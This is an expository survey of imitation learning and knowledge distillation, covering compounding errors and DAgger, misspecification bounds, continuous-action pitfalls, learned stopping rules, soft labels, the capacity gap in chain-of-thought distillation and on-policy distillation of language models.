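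*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reports an example of this from Super Mario Bros. The teacher, a planning program, always jumped over obstacles from some distance. The student sometimes walked right up to an obstacle and got stuck there, because no demonstration started from that position. Further demonstrations didn't help, since they contained the same early jumps.

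### Errors that grow with the square of the task's length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how much such mistakes can worsen the student's performance. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the teacher always takes the same action in the same situation. Let ε_t be the probability that the student's action differs from the teacher's at step t, measured in the situations the teacher meets, and let ε be the average of ε_t over the T steps.

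Until its first mistake, the student is exactly where the teacher would be, so the probability that the first mistake happens at step t is at most ε_t. After that, the demonstrations guarantee nothing about the student's behaviour, and in the worst case it loses 1 at each of the T − t + 1 steps from t onwards. With J for the expected total cost,

$$J(\pi_S)-J(\pi_T)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\;=\;T^2\varepsilon$$

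A longer task gives the student more chances to make a mistake and more steps that each mistake can disrupt, which is why T appears twice.

Consider a student that errs 1% of the time at each step and never recovers. The probability that it is off course at step t is 1 − 0.99^t, so over 100 steps the expected number of steps off course is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^{t}\right)\approx 37$$

Suppose a student has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and its first mistake spoils that step and every later one. On average, it loses about 37 steps of a 100-step task, compared with 1 if each mistake spoiled only its own step. In a 50-step task it loses about 11, so doubling the length more than triples the loss. Doubling has a smaller effect once the task is long enough that a mistake is almost certain. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% lowers the loss over 100 steps to about 5.

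Errors can compound even if the student can recover from them. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a student predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. In training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own prediction. A student with a 1% error rate in training can get about 29 of 100 items wrong in use.

### DAgger

If the demonstrations don't show what to do after a mistake, the teacher can add that information once the student has made some. Ross and colleagues proposed a method for this called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works in rounds:

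1. The teacher performs the task, and the student learns from the recordings by behaviour cloning.
2. The student performs the task, including any mistakes.
3. The teacher labels each situation the student reached with the action the teacher would have taken there.
4. The student retrains on all the data from every round so far, and the process returns to step 2.

At the end, engineers keep the student version that performs best in validation. The teacher can also take some of the actions in early rounds, because a poor student spends much of its time in situations that a better one would never reach.

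The benefit depends on how easily the teacher could repair a mistake. Suppose the student errs with probability ε in the situations its own behaviour leads to, and a mistake adds at most u to the total loss if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If we replace the teacher with the student one step at a time, each replacement matters only when the student errs at that step, and then it adds at most u. Over T steps, the extra loss is at most uTε. With 100 steps, an error rate of 1% and u = 3, this is 3, whereas the bound for cloning is 100. On a cliff path where even the teacher cannot recover from a slip, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for cloning.

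In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a student learned from a person how to steer on a track that floats in space. With behaviour cloning, it fell off just as often after many laps of demonstrations as after a few, because most of the laps were very similar. After five rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, it almost never fell, and after 15 rounds it never did. In Super Mario Bros., students trained with DAgger got stuck in early rounds, received labels for those positions and learned to free themselves. On average, they travelled about 3,000 units through stages about 4,250 units long.

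DAgger helped less with reading handwritten words, where the student uses its guess for one letter as a clue to the next. The student identified 83.6% of the letters correctly with cloning and 85.5% with DAgger. A wrong guess changes only a small part of the student's next input, because the image of the next letter stays the same.

DAgger requires a teacher that is available during training, because old recordings don't contain labels for the new situations the student reaches. The student also has to make mistakes as it trains, which is dangerous on a real road. On-policy distillation is a similar method for language models, whose mistakes in training do little harm.

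The student must also be able to carry out the corrections. If a person would recover from a skid by turning the wheel faster than the car's motor can, the person's label is no use to the car. DAgger guarantees only that, after enough rounds, some version of the student has an error rate close to that of the best single policy in Π on all the situations collected. If no policy in Π fits the corrections well, even the best policy's error rate is high, and more rounds won't lower it.

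### When behaviour cloning is enough

In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra proved that behaviour cloning can avoid compounding errors altogether if the student can represent the teacher's policy. Rohatgi and colleagues explain that this result underlies the bound of 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n on the squared distance between the student's and the teacher's behaviour. The bound does not include the length of the task. With a million possible policies (|Π|), 10,000 demonstrations (n) and δ at 5%, the distance is at most 0.058. If each complete attempt receives a score between 0 and 1, the student's average score is then at most 0.058 below the teacher's, whether an attempt takes 100 steps or 10,000.

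This is compatible with the quadratic bound, which treats the error rate per step as fixed. The behaviour-cloning loss adds up the penalties over a whole demonstration, so a student with a low loss predicts the whole sequence of actions well. If the same policy applies at every step, a longer task provides more examples per demonstration, so the error per step falls. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, being able to consult the teacher during training cannot improve on this result.

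The result requires the teacher's policy to be in Π and the logarithm of Π's size to be much smaller than the number of demonstrations. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* objects that these are strong assumptions about exactly how the teacher behaves. They probably don't hold for the kart, because the student computed its steering as a weighted sum of the colours in a 25-by-19 image, and a person's steering is unlikely to be such a sum.

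### Longer texts under misspecification

When the teacher's policy is outside Π, the length of the task matters again. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that there are cases where the best policy in Π is within a squared distance ε² of the teacher, while behaviour cloning picks one whose squared distance is at least proportional to

$$\min(1,\;\varepsilon^2 H)$$

where H is the number of steps, or of tokens in a text. Cloning can therefore choose a bad policy even though a good one is available and the data are unlimited.

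Suppose, for example, that the prompt fully determines the teacher's text, and that one prompt in a thousand is in Welsh. The student can learn only one of two policies. Policy A reproduces the teacher's text perfectly in every other language but gives the right token a probability of 1% in Welsh. Policy B gives the right token a probability of 99.6% in every language.

Policy A's average loss per token is 0.001 × 4.6 = 0.0046, and policy B's is 0.0040, so behaviour cloning selects B. But B writes a 100-token text without an error only 67% of the time, and a 1,000-token text only 2% of the time. Policy A would fail on one prompt in a thousand at any length. The loss favours B because it penalizes A again for each token of a Welsh text that was already wrong.

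A method that compared whole texts would choose A. Rohatgi and colleagues show that such a method exists in principle and keeps the student's squared distance within a constant factor of the best available, for any H. It is impractical because it requires solving a difficult optimization problem in which policies compete against each other. Rohatgi and colleagues also improve the usual loss so that the factor is never much more than H, even where it could otherwise be infinite. The improved loss needs the teacher's probabilities as well as its actions.

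They also prove that no loss that adds up penalties step by step, including those used in interactive methods such as DAgger, can do fundamentally better than a factor proportional to H. For a simple class of language models, they show that reducing the factor far below this level is computationally hard under a standard assumption from cryptography. When there are only two possible tokens, more computation can still divide the factor by any chosen constant.

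### Practising where the student can go

A student that can't avoid every mistake should at least avoid the serious ones, and it may have to make mistakes to learn which ones are serious. In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues distinguish three sources of error in imitation: optimization error, which arises when training fails to find the best policy in Π; finite-sample error, which arises when there are too few demonstrations; and misspecification.

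In one form of inverse reinforcement learning, the student practises the task between updates of the inferred reward. Practising from the normal starting point can take a very long time, because the student may have to try many sequences of actions before one earns any reward. Earlier methods therefore start each attempt from a situation in the teacher's demonstrations, which may be close to the goal. This works well if the student can eventually do what the teacher does.

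Under misspecification, starting the student's practice from situations the teacher visited can fail in two ways. The student may be unable to reach those situations on its own. A humanoid robot might learn to land a backflip from the halfway point without ever being able to jump that high. Or the student may reach them but be unable to continue as the teacher did, like a robot that brings a peg to a hole but can't feel its way in. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues propose starting practice instead from situations that the best policy in the student's policy class Π would visit. Nobody knows that policy in advance, but recordings of similar robots, even clumsy ones, may include many of the same situations.

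For their method, GUITAR, they prove that with unlimited demonstrations the student's total reward over T steps falls short of the teacher's by at most

$$T\,\varepsilon_\Pi+T^2\,\varepsilon_{\text{practice}}+T\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{R}|}{n}}$$

The last two terms shrink with more accurate practice and with more updates n to the reward, which is chosen from a set ℛ. The first term does not shrink with either. It contains ε_Π, the largest gap between the improvement that the best possible actions would bring and the improvement that policies in Π can bring. This term grows only linearly with T if ε_Π stays about the same for longer tasks, but ε_Π can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because the paper cites a proof that without one, the number of questions or trials can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even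 when the student can consult a teacher.

In the experiments, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze. In one version, a barrier blocked the teacher's route for the student only, and GUITAR was the only interactive method that solved the maze. In another, a time limit kept the student from reaching the second half, and GUITAR learned faster than a method that started from the teacher's situations. In other tasks, the student's limbs and joints differed from the teacher's, so it couldn't start from the teacher's positions without deforming its body. There, GUITAR learned faster than a method that practised from the normal start. Behaviour cloning did poorly throughout.

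These comparisons give GUITAR an advantage, because its practice situations came from an optimal policy for the student's own body and maze. Anyone with such a policy would already have solved the problem, so the main results indicate how much good starting points can help rather than how much ordinary recordings would. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis ignores whether any policy can recover from a mistake, which matters most on tasks that resemble a cliff path.

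### Smooth students and continuous actions

The guarantees for cloning with a finite set of actions do not extend to continuous actions such as steering angles or motor forces. A student whose steering angle is always off by a thousandth of a degree differs from the teacher at every step. If every difference counts as a mistake, ε is 1 and the quadratic bound is useless. The distance in Foster and colleagues' guarantee has the same problem when the teacher always chooses one exact angle in a given situation.

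It would be natural to measure the size of the errors instead and to expect small errors to have small effects. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that this can fail even in systems that are stable, meaning that the effects of any disturbance die out exponentially, both when left alone and under the teacher's control. They construct tasks in which a smooth, deterministic student can match the demonstrations to within an error of about ε_n after n demonstrations, but any such student has an error in use of at least

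$$C\,\min\left\{1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\;\frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

on at least one of the tasks. C is a constant, and L and M limit how steep and how curved the student's policy can be. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

The core of the proof is a pair of systems that look the same in the demonstrations. In one case of their construction, the state consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the actions u₁ and u₂ are added to them at each step:

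$$\text{System 1:}\quad x_1\leftarrow 1.5x_1+0.75x_2+u_1,\qquad x_2\leftarrow -0.75x_1+u_2$$

$$\text{System 2:}\quad x_1\leftarrow -0.875x_1+0.75x_2+u_1,\qquad x_2\leftarrow u_2$$

In the demonstrations, x₁ starts at zero and the teacher keeps it there with the action u₁ = −0.75x₂. The recordings from both systems are identical and contain no information about how the teacher would respond if x₁ were not zero.

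If the student did nothing, any disturbance would eventually die out in either system. In system 1, a disturbance in x₁ changes x₂, which then pushes x₁ back, but imitating the teacher's action cancels that push. Near zero, a smooth student also responds to x₁ roughly in proportion, adding a·x₁ to u₁, where a is a constant. Each step then multiplies a small error in x₁ by 1.5 + a in system 1 and by a − 0.875 in system 2. The teacher uses a = −1.5 in system 1 and a = 0.875 in system 2, which removes the error at once. A student that has no information about which system it is in can do no better than a = −0.3125. The error then grows by a factor of 1.1875 per step in both systems, reaching nearly 1,000 times its original size after 40 steps. The full construction adds an initial step at which the student cannot avoid some small error in x₁.

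The theorem covers every method that learns only from demonstrations, including inverse reinforcement learning without practice and methods that know the true reward. A student that knew how the system responds to its actions could rule out the wrong value of a. The theorem also covers students that add the same random noise in every situation, but other kinds of policy can escape it:

- A student with memory can observe how x₁ changed after its last action, work out which system it is in and choose the right correction.
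- A student can choose randomly between a = −1.5 and a = 0.875 at each step. It has an even chance of removing the error each time, so the error survives ten steps with a probability of only one in 1,024, although by then it is very large.
- A student whose policy is not smooth can switch between the two corrections depending on the size of the error.

Two related techniques are popular in robotics. A diffusion policy generates actions by a random process that can favour several different actions in the same situation. Action chunking makes the student commit to several actions at a time without looking at their effects, which gives a stable system time to damp errors by itself. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that if the system is stable when left alone, fairly short chunks are enough to keep errors from growing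 with the length of the task.

When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated their difficult system, the cloned student's error when controlling the system rose during training, while its loss on held-back demonstrations fell. Diffusion policies did better, and improved further when they chose actions in chunks of four or eight. Random actions outperformed all the trained policies because the system damped their effects. The researchers designed this system to be hard, so the results don't indicate how often real robots encounter the problem.

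Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is unstable when left alone, the error can double at every step, up to a fixed limit, for any student that learns only from ordinary demonstrations, whatever kind of policy it uses. More varied demonstrations can prevent this. If the teacher's recordings are spread out smoothly around its usual path, plain behaviour cloning keeps the student's error in use roughly proportional to its error on the demonstrations, even for some unstable systems. One way to get such recordings is to add random noise to the teacher's actions, so that the teacher has to correct the disturbances and the student can learn from the corrections. Unlike DAgger, this doesn't require the teacher to be available while the student trains.

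### Learning when to stop

Even a student that imitates its teacher perfectly in training can fail if its surroundings change. *Learning When to Stop*, a 2026 paper by Goel, Pei and Wang, gives the example of a car that has learned to drive on dry roads and is then caught in a blizzard. No amount of dry-road data determines how the teacher would take a bend on ice. The paper therefore allows the student to stop, for instance by pulling over.

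The student receives complete demonstrations from the old environment, but only recordings of the situations the same teacher went through in the new one, without the teacher's actions. Such recordings are like dashcam videos, which show the road but not the position of the steering wheel. The student must rarely stop in the old environment, and in the new one it must do almost as well as the teacher until it stops.

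The method, SeqRejectron, starts with all the policies that fit the demonstrations perfectly. It picks one for the student to follow and a few others as validators. The student stops as soon as any validator would take a different action. Suppose one policy turns the wheel according to the curve of the road, while another also turns it more gently when there is less grip. The car drives normally on dry roads, where the two policies always agree, but on ice they disagree, so it pulls over before acting on a rule that the demonstrations never tested.

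Checking every policy that fits would make the student stop far too often. Goel and colleagues prove that a small set of validators is enough, and that its size does not depend on the length of the task or the number of policies. They use the recordings from the new environment to choose validators that disagree with the student where it matters. With n recordings of each kind, the stopping rate in the old environment and the extra cost in the new one, as a share of the largest possible cost, are both at most

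$$6\sqrt{\frac{6k\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where k is 7 for a confidence of 95%. With a million policies and a million recordings of each kind, this is about 14%. It would be the same for a task ten times as long, provided that neither the set of policies nor the largest possible total cost grows.

This version requires a deterministic teacher whose policy is in Π. If the teacher acts partly at random, a single disagreement is weak evidence, so the student adds up small differences between the policies' probabilities and stops when the total exceeds a limit. If Π does not contain the teacher's policy, there may be no policy in Π that fits the demonstrations perfectly, so the method penalizes policies that fit poorly instead of excluding them. The guarantees then weaken gradually as the misspecification increases.

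The rule does not teach the student how to drive on ice. The limit on stopping applies only to the old environment, so the car may pull over in every blizzard. The guarantee also covers only what happens before the student stops, which is reasonable for a car that can reach a lay-by but not for a drone that has to stay in the air.

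## Distilling a large network into a smaller one

Engineers often choose a student they know cannot fully reproduce its teacher, because a small network is cheaper and faster to run. They hope that the teacher's outputs will make the small network better than the original training data alone would.

### Soft labels

A photograph in an ordinary collection has one label, such as "BMW". A trained network gives a probability to every possible label, and a student can learn from all of these probabilities, called soft labels. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) explain in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* that a good network may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability for this picture, but one still many times larger than the probability of "carrot". Unlike the correct label alone, soft labels show which mistakes would be nearly reasonable, so the student can learn something from them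 about how the teacher generalizes.

Such small probabilities hardly affect the loss, so Hinton and colleagues enlarge them. A network first computes a score z for each label and then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature T is normally 1. Suppose the teacher's scores are 10 for "BMW", 4 for "garbage truck" and −2 for "carrot". At T = 1 the probabilities are 99.75%, 0.25% and 0.0006%. At T = 4 they are about 79%, 18% and 4%, so a student that treats trucks and carrots alike has a noticeably higher loss. The teacher and student both use the higher temperature during training, and the student returns to T = 1 afterwards.

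In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained only on the correct labels made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's soft labels, it made 74. Another student never saw a 3 during distillation, but it still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test after the researchers raised its general tendency to answer "3". The teacher's soft labels for other digits included some probability of a 3, which was enough for the student to learn what a 3 looks like.

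The best temperature depended on the student's size. With 300 or more units in each layer, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well, but with only 30 units, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better. At high temperatures, the student has to match the scores of labels to which the teacher gives a probability near zero. A very small student apparently does better without matching those scores.

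### Students that do not match their teachers

A student can become more accurate without making the same predictions as its teacher. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured accuracy separately from fidelity, their term for how closely the student's predictions match the teacher's. One of their measures of fidelity is the share of test cases in which both give the same answer.

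On simple images of digits, a student with the same architecture as its teacher agreed with it more than 99% of the time, given enough examples. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, such a pair agreed on fewer than 80% of the test images, even with 50,000 artificial images added to the training set. Lack of capacity cannot explain this, because the student could have represented the teacher's function exactly. With few training images, the student was more accurate than its teacher, so it cannot have copied the teacher exactly, and its accuracy fell as agreement rose.

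Closer agreement is more useful when the teacher is much better than the student. When the teacher was five networks whose predictions were averaged, the best training method reached 86% agreement. But students trained by a different teacher often agreed with the five-network teacher almost as much. Much of the agreement therefore comes from accurate networks tending to be right about the same images.

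Stanton and colleagues attributed the student's failure to match its teacher to optimization. More varied training images should help the student identify the teacher's function, but they also made the teacher harder to match on those images. With the most heavily altered images, agreement on the training images was only 60%. Longer training helped little. Increasing training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data raised a smaller network's agreement on the training images from 79% to 83%.

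They then started the student part of the way towards the teacher's final weights:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=\lambda\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{random}}$$

With λ at 0.25 or below, the student settled on a poor match to the teacher, but at 0.375 it reached nearly 100% agreement. A perfect solution existed in every case, but gradient descent found it only when the student started nearby. Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights did not increase their agreement on test images, which was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from random weights.

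Later work has also found that distilled students do not fully match their teachers. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) compared distilled students with controls. A mid-sized image classifier disagreed with its larger teacher on 26.4% of images without distillation and on 23.5% with the strongest distillation. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) never found a student that matched its teacher perfectly either, but it did find that on small datasets, students that agreed more with their teachers gained more accuracy.

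Capacity also limits distillation when the student is extremely small. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) tested networks that classify sprays of particles from collisions. Distillation brought students closer to their teachers in all 30 pairs of the main experiment, and on average it more than halved the KL divergence between their predictions. But a student with only 1,000 parameters was as far from its teacher with distillation as without it. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) proves a corresponding result for a simple classification model. A low-capacity student learns only the part of the teacher's information that it can represent, even though the training examples may reveal a great deal about the teacher.

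### The capacity gap

A better teacher can produce a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. Cho and Hariharan (2019) reported it for image classifiers in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, looked for it in language models that write a chain of thought, the reasoning text before the answer.

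The ten students learned by behaviour cloning from solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. One comparison used two teachers of the same size. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long chains of reasoning in which it reconsidered its own steps, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote short ones. The other comparison used teachers with 72 billion and 3 billion weights. The table shows each student's average score on five mathematics benchmarks after training.

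| Student and billions of weights | Long chains | Short chains | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2, 1 | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
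| Llama-3.2, 3 | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.3, 70 | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

All five students with 3 billion weights or fewer did better with short chains, and all five larger ones did better with long chains. Teacher size mattered less for small students. Only the three smallest did better with the small teacher, by 0.8 to 3.5 points.

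Li and colleagues suspect that small students know too little about the subject. A version of the 1.5-billion-weight student that specialized in mathematics lost much less from training on long chains. They also found that the tokens whose ranking changed most during training were mostly stylistic, such as "wait" and "But". They propose mixing one part long chains with four parts short ones. The 3-billion-weight Qwen student scored 45.9 with this mix, higher than with either kind of chain alone.

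Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, repeated the experiment for the Qwen students with the published data and code. They also tested the students before distillation, and in most cases the students scored higher then than they did afterwards. Students trained on short chains may therefore have scored higher only because short chains did less damage. They don't settle why the training did harm, but students whose weights were updated fewer times tended to lose less. They attribute most of the apparent benefit of mixing chains to training settings that reduced the number of updates.

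They object to two more features of the original design. It used only problems that both teachers had solved, so the stronger teacher could not contribute solutions to problems the weaker one had failed. Seven of the ten students were also about as large as the small teacher or larger, although engineers usually distil to get a smaller model.

For their own test, Kajitsuka and colleagues selected 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a varied collection of reasoning problems. On each task, the teachers outscored the untrained students by more than 30 percentage points on average. All students were smaller than their teachers, and each teacher supplied all its correct solutions. Distillation consistently helped on 11 tasks when the teachers differed in size (14 and 72 billion weights) and on 10 when they differed in the length of their reasoning.

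The researchers counted a task as showing a capacity gap if the weaker teacher produced the better student at the smallest student sizes and this advantage shrank or reversed for larger students. They found this pattern in 8 of 11 tasks when comparing teachers by size and in 2 of 10 when comparing them by reasoning length. In tasks where one teacher was clearly stronger, its students were better than the other teacher's or about as good. The researchers therefore advise engineers to check first that distillation helps at all, and then to prefer the stronger teacher if the difference between the teachers is large.

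Eight of 11 tasks is a large share, but the evidence for each is weak. Most results come from a single training run and about 100 test questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points. When Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated four tasks with three random seeds each, no capacity gap appeared reliably. Their advice to prefer stronger teachers rests mainly on two tasks, in which the stronger teacher supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many examples. Most of its advantage disappeared when both teachers supplied the same number of examples.

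Li and colleagues used the same problems for both teachers, which isolates the effect of the text. Their design can therefore show that some reasoning is harder for a small student to learn from, but not whether distillation is worthwhile or which teacher an engineer should choose. With the later design, researchers can answer both questions for the tasks it covers, but they can't separate the effect of the quality of a teacher's reasoning from the effect of the number of examples.

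*Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which the best teacher size grew roughly in proportion to student size. Kajitsuka and colleagues point out that the students in that work were cut-down copies of their teachers, whereas engineers usually start from a separately trained model.

### On-policy distillation

The students in these experiments learned from text that the teacher had written. On-policy distillation uses the student's own text instead, so the student gets feedback on its own mistakes, as in DAgger. Developers of recent models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 use the method. The usual loss is the reverse-KL version of the distillation loss, added up over the positions t of the student's reply y to a prompt x:

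$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}\Big[\sum_{t}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Calculating the divergence over the whole vocabulary is expensive, so a common shortcut considers only the token the student actually wrote. Its score is

$$A_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_S(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Training raises a token's probability if its score is positive and lowers it if the score is negative. For example, if the student gave a token it wrote a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 10%, the score is −1.79.

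The student can only receive a score for tokens that it writes. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, calculate how much one update changes the probability p of the written token. If there are only two possible tokens, a small step of size η changes it by about

$$\Delta p\approx 2\eta\,A\,p\,(1-p)^2$$

The student can be very wrong and still learn very little from a step. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 90%. If the student gives it 30%, A is 1.10, and a step with η = 0.1 raises p by about 0.03. If the student gives it 0.01%, A is 9.1, but p rises by only 0.0002. In the second case, the student also generates the token 3,000 times less often. It nearly always generates the other token instead, and the teacher's low score for that token also has almost no effect, because p is then close to 1 and the factor (1 − p)² is close to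 zero.

This may explain a result in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026). A student learned from its teacher how to chain several look-ups in a table, but it looked up the wrong numbers, for example 0135 instead of 8135. The student learned the numbers when it was trained with forward KL, which penalizes it for giving a low probability to what the teacher would write.

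### Compatible ways of reasoning

Most recent experiments on why on-policy distillation fails use mathematics problems. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared two teachers for the same student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A base model has been trained to predict text, but not to follow instructions or solve problems. One teacher was a base model with 4 billion weights that the researchers had trained further by reinforcement learning, and the other was the standard instruction-following model of the same size. The first teacher scored slightly lower on the benchmarks, but the student scored higher after learning from it than from the second.

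To measure how similarly two models reason, Li, Zuo and colleagues count how many of their 16 most probable next tokens the models share at each position. The overlap was higher from the start with the first teacher. The second pair's overlap caught up later in training, but its student's scores did not. Overlap may not be the only reason for the gap in scores, because the students practised on the problem set that the first teacher had used for reinforcement learning. In a later experiment by the same researchers, students learned better from a teacher on problems that the teacher had trained on.

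In another experiment, Li, Zuo and colleagues used a weaker model to teach a stronger one. Thestudent, JustRL-1.5B, had been made by training the teacher, R1-Distill-1.5B, further with reinforcement learning. Distillation removed almost exactly what the student had gained from that training. The student fell to the same level when the teacher was a 7-billion-weight model from the same family as R1-Distill-1.5B, even though this teacher scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B had before distillation. On-policy distillation pulls the student towards the teacher's way of writing, and a high score alone doesn't make that way better for this student.

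In the normal direction, the student, R1-Distill-1.5B, closed more than 80% of its accuracy gap with the teacher, JustRL-1.5B. The token overlap between the two models rose from about 72% to over 91%, and the shared tokens carried 97% to 99% of the models' total probability. With the 7-billion-weight teacher, the overlap stagnated and the student did not improve. Training only on the shared tokens worked nearly as well as training on all 16 tokens.

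A warm-up can help if overlap is too low at the start. Li, Zuo and colleagues first trained the base student on 200,000 solutions written by the instruction-following teacher, then used on-policy distillation. This student began the second stage with much higher overlap and ended with better scores than one without a warm-up. It had also received far more training, so the higher overlap may not explain the better scores.

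*Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a warm-up did not help with two other pairs of models. Final accuracy was 40.2% with the warm-up and 42.7% without it for one pair, and 22.6% with it and 22.7% without it for the other. In both pairs, the student came from the same family as its teacher and had already received similar further training, so these students may have had less to gain from becoming familiar with the teacher's style.

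Zhao and colleagues also compared larger teachers with teachers that were copies of the student improved through reinforcement learning. Students taught by the improved copies closed 71% and 77% of the accuracy gap to their teacher, while those taught by larger models closed between 13% and 47.5%. But the largest absolute gain came from a larger teacher, which raised its student's accuracy by 22.8 points, compared with 12.0 and 7.7 for the improved copies, because the initial gap was so wide.

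With larger teachers the loss stopped falling early. For very small steps, Zhao and colleagues show that it changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dt}=-2\mu(1+\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}$$

Here μ measures the size of the gradient relative to the remaining loss. Each update also changes what the student writes next, and α is positive if that change helps and negative if it hinders. In the runs they analysed with larger teachers, their estimate of μ fell about tenfold while more than 60% of the loss remained. They have not established why. They prove that the loss keeps falling if the teacher's weights are close enough to the student's, which is consistent with the success of the improved copies.

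### Agreement on bad text

A student can have high overlap with its teacher and still produce bad text. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports students that repeated the same sentence over and over. Once a sentence has appeared many times in a row, language models, including the teacher, give another repetition a high probability. Sixteen repetitions reduced the divergence between teacher and student by a factor of 63. During training, the share of texts with such loops rose from 17% to 48%, and the teacher's scores did little to discourage them.

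Yu and colleagues therefore trained a student only on selected positions in its text. Training on the 60% of positions where it agreed most with its teacher gave a score of 7.2%, against a baseline of 6.9%. Training on the 20% where they disagreed most gave 14.6%. Li, Zuo and colleagues found that training on shared tokens is enough, which seems to contradict this result, but they left out tokens at each position rather than whole positions, and their two models were already similar. When the two models differ greatly, the positions where they disagree contain most of what the student still has to learn.

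But some disagreements are harmful to train on. In one batch, Zhang, Liao and colleagues found that a base student had ended its text with a token that was about six billion times less probable under the teacher than under the student. All positions share the same weights, so the correction at this position also changed the student's behaviour at the others. It accounted for 32% of such side effects among the 200 positions they examined. When they updated the student on one position at a time, the probability of the token it had written there nearly always moved in the direction of the token's score, but in ordinary training it did so only about half the time.

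The teacher's feedback also becomes less useful later in a long text. Li, Zuo and colleagues cut off students' solutions at various points and let the teacher continue. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000, because the teacher could hardly help given what the student had already written. Training on long texts can therefore waste effort. In *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) limited students' texts during training to the first 10% of the maximum length. The average score fell from 54.8% to 53.3% in one pair of models and rose from 73.0% to 74.1% in another, and training took less than a fifth of the time.

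### The best-scoring teacher

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, distilled four teachers into Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The highest-scoring teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model improved by reinforcement learning, averaged 65.4% on seven benchmarks, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model improved in the same way averaged 50.2%. But the larger model produced the worst student, which stayed near 2% on a difficult mathematics competition during training. The smaller model's student had the highest final score on that competition.

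Wang and colleagues explain this by comparing the teacher's scores for the student's correct and incorrect answers:

$$\mathcal{I}=\mathbb{E}\big[\bar A\mid\text{correct}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\bar A\mid\text{incorrect}\big]$$

Ā is the average of A over all tokens in an answer. If it is −0.2 for correct answers and −0.1 for incorrect ones, 𝓘 is −0.1, and training discourages the correct answers more. For the best-scoring teacher, 𝓘 stayed negative. A negative 𝓘 can't explain every failure, because Li, Zuo and colleagues found that a teacher that failed to improve its student still scored correct answers higher than incorrect ones, and distinguished between them about as well as a successful teacher did.

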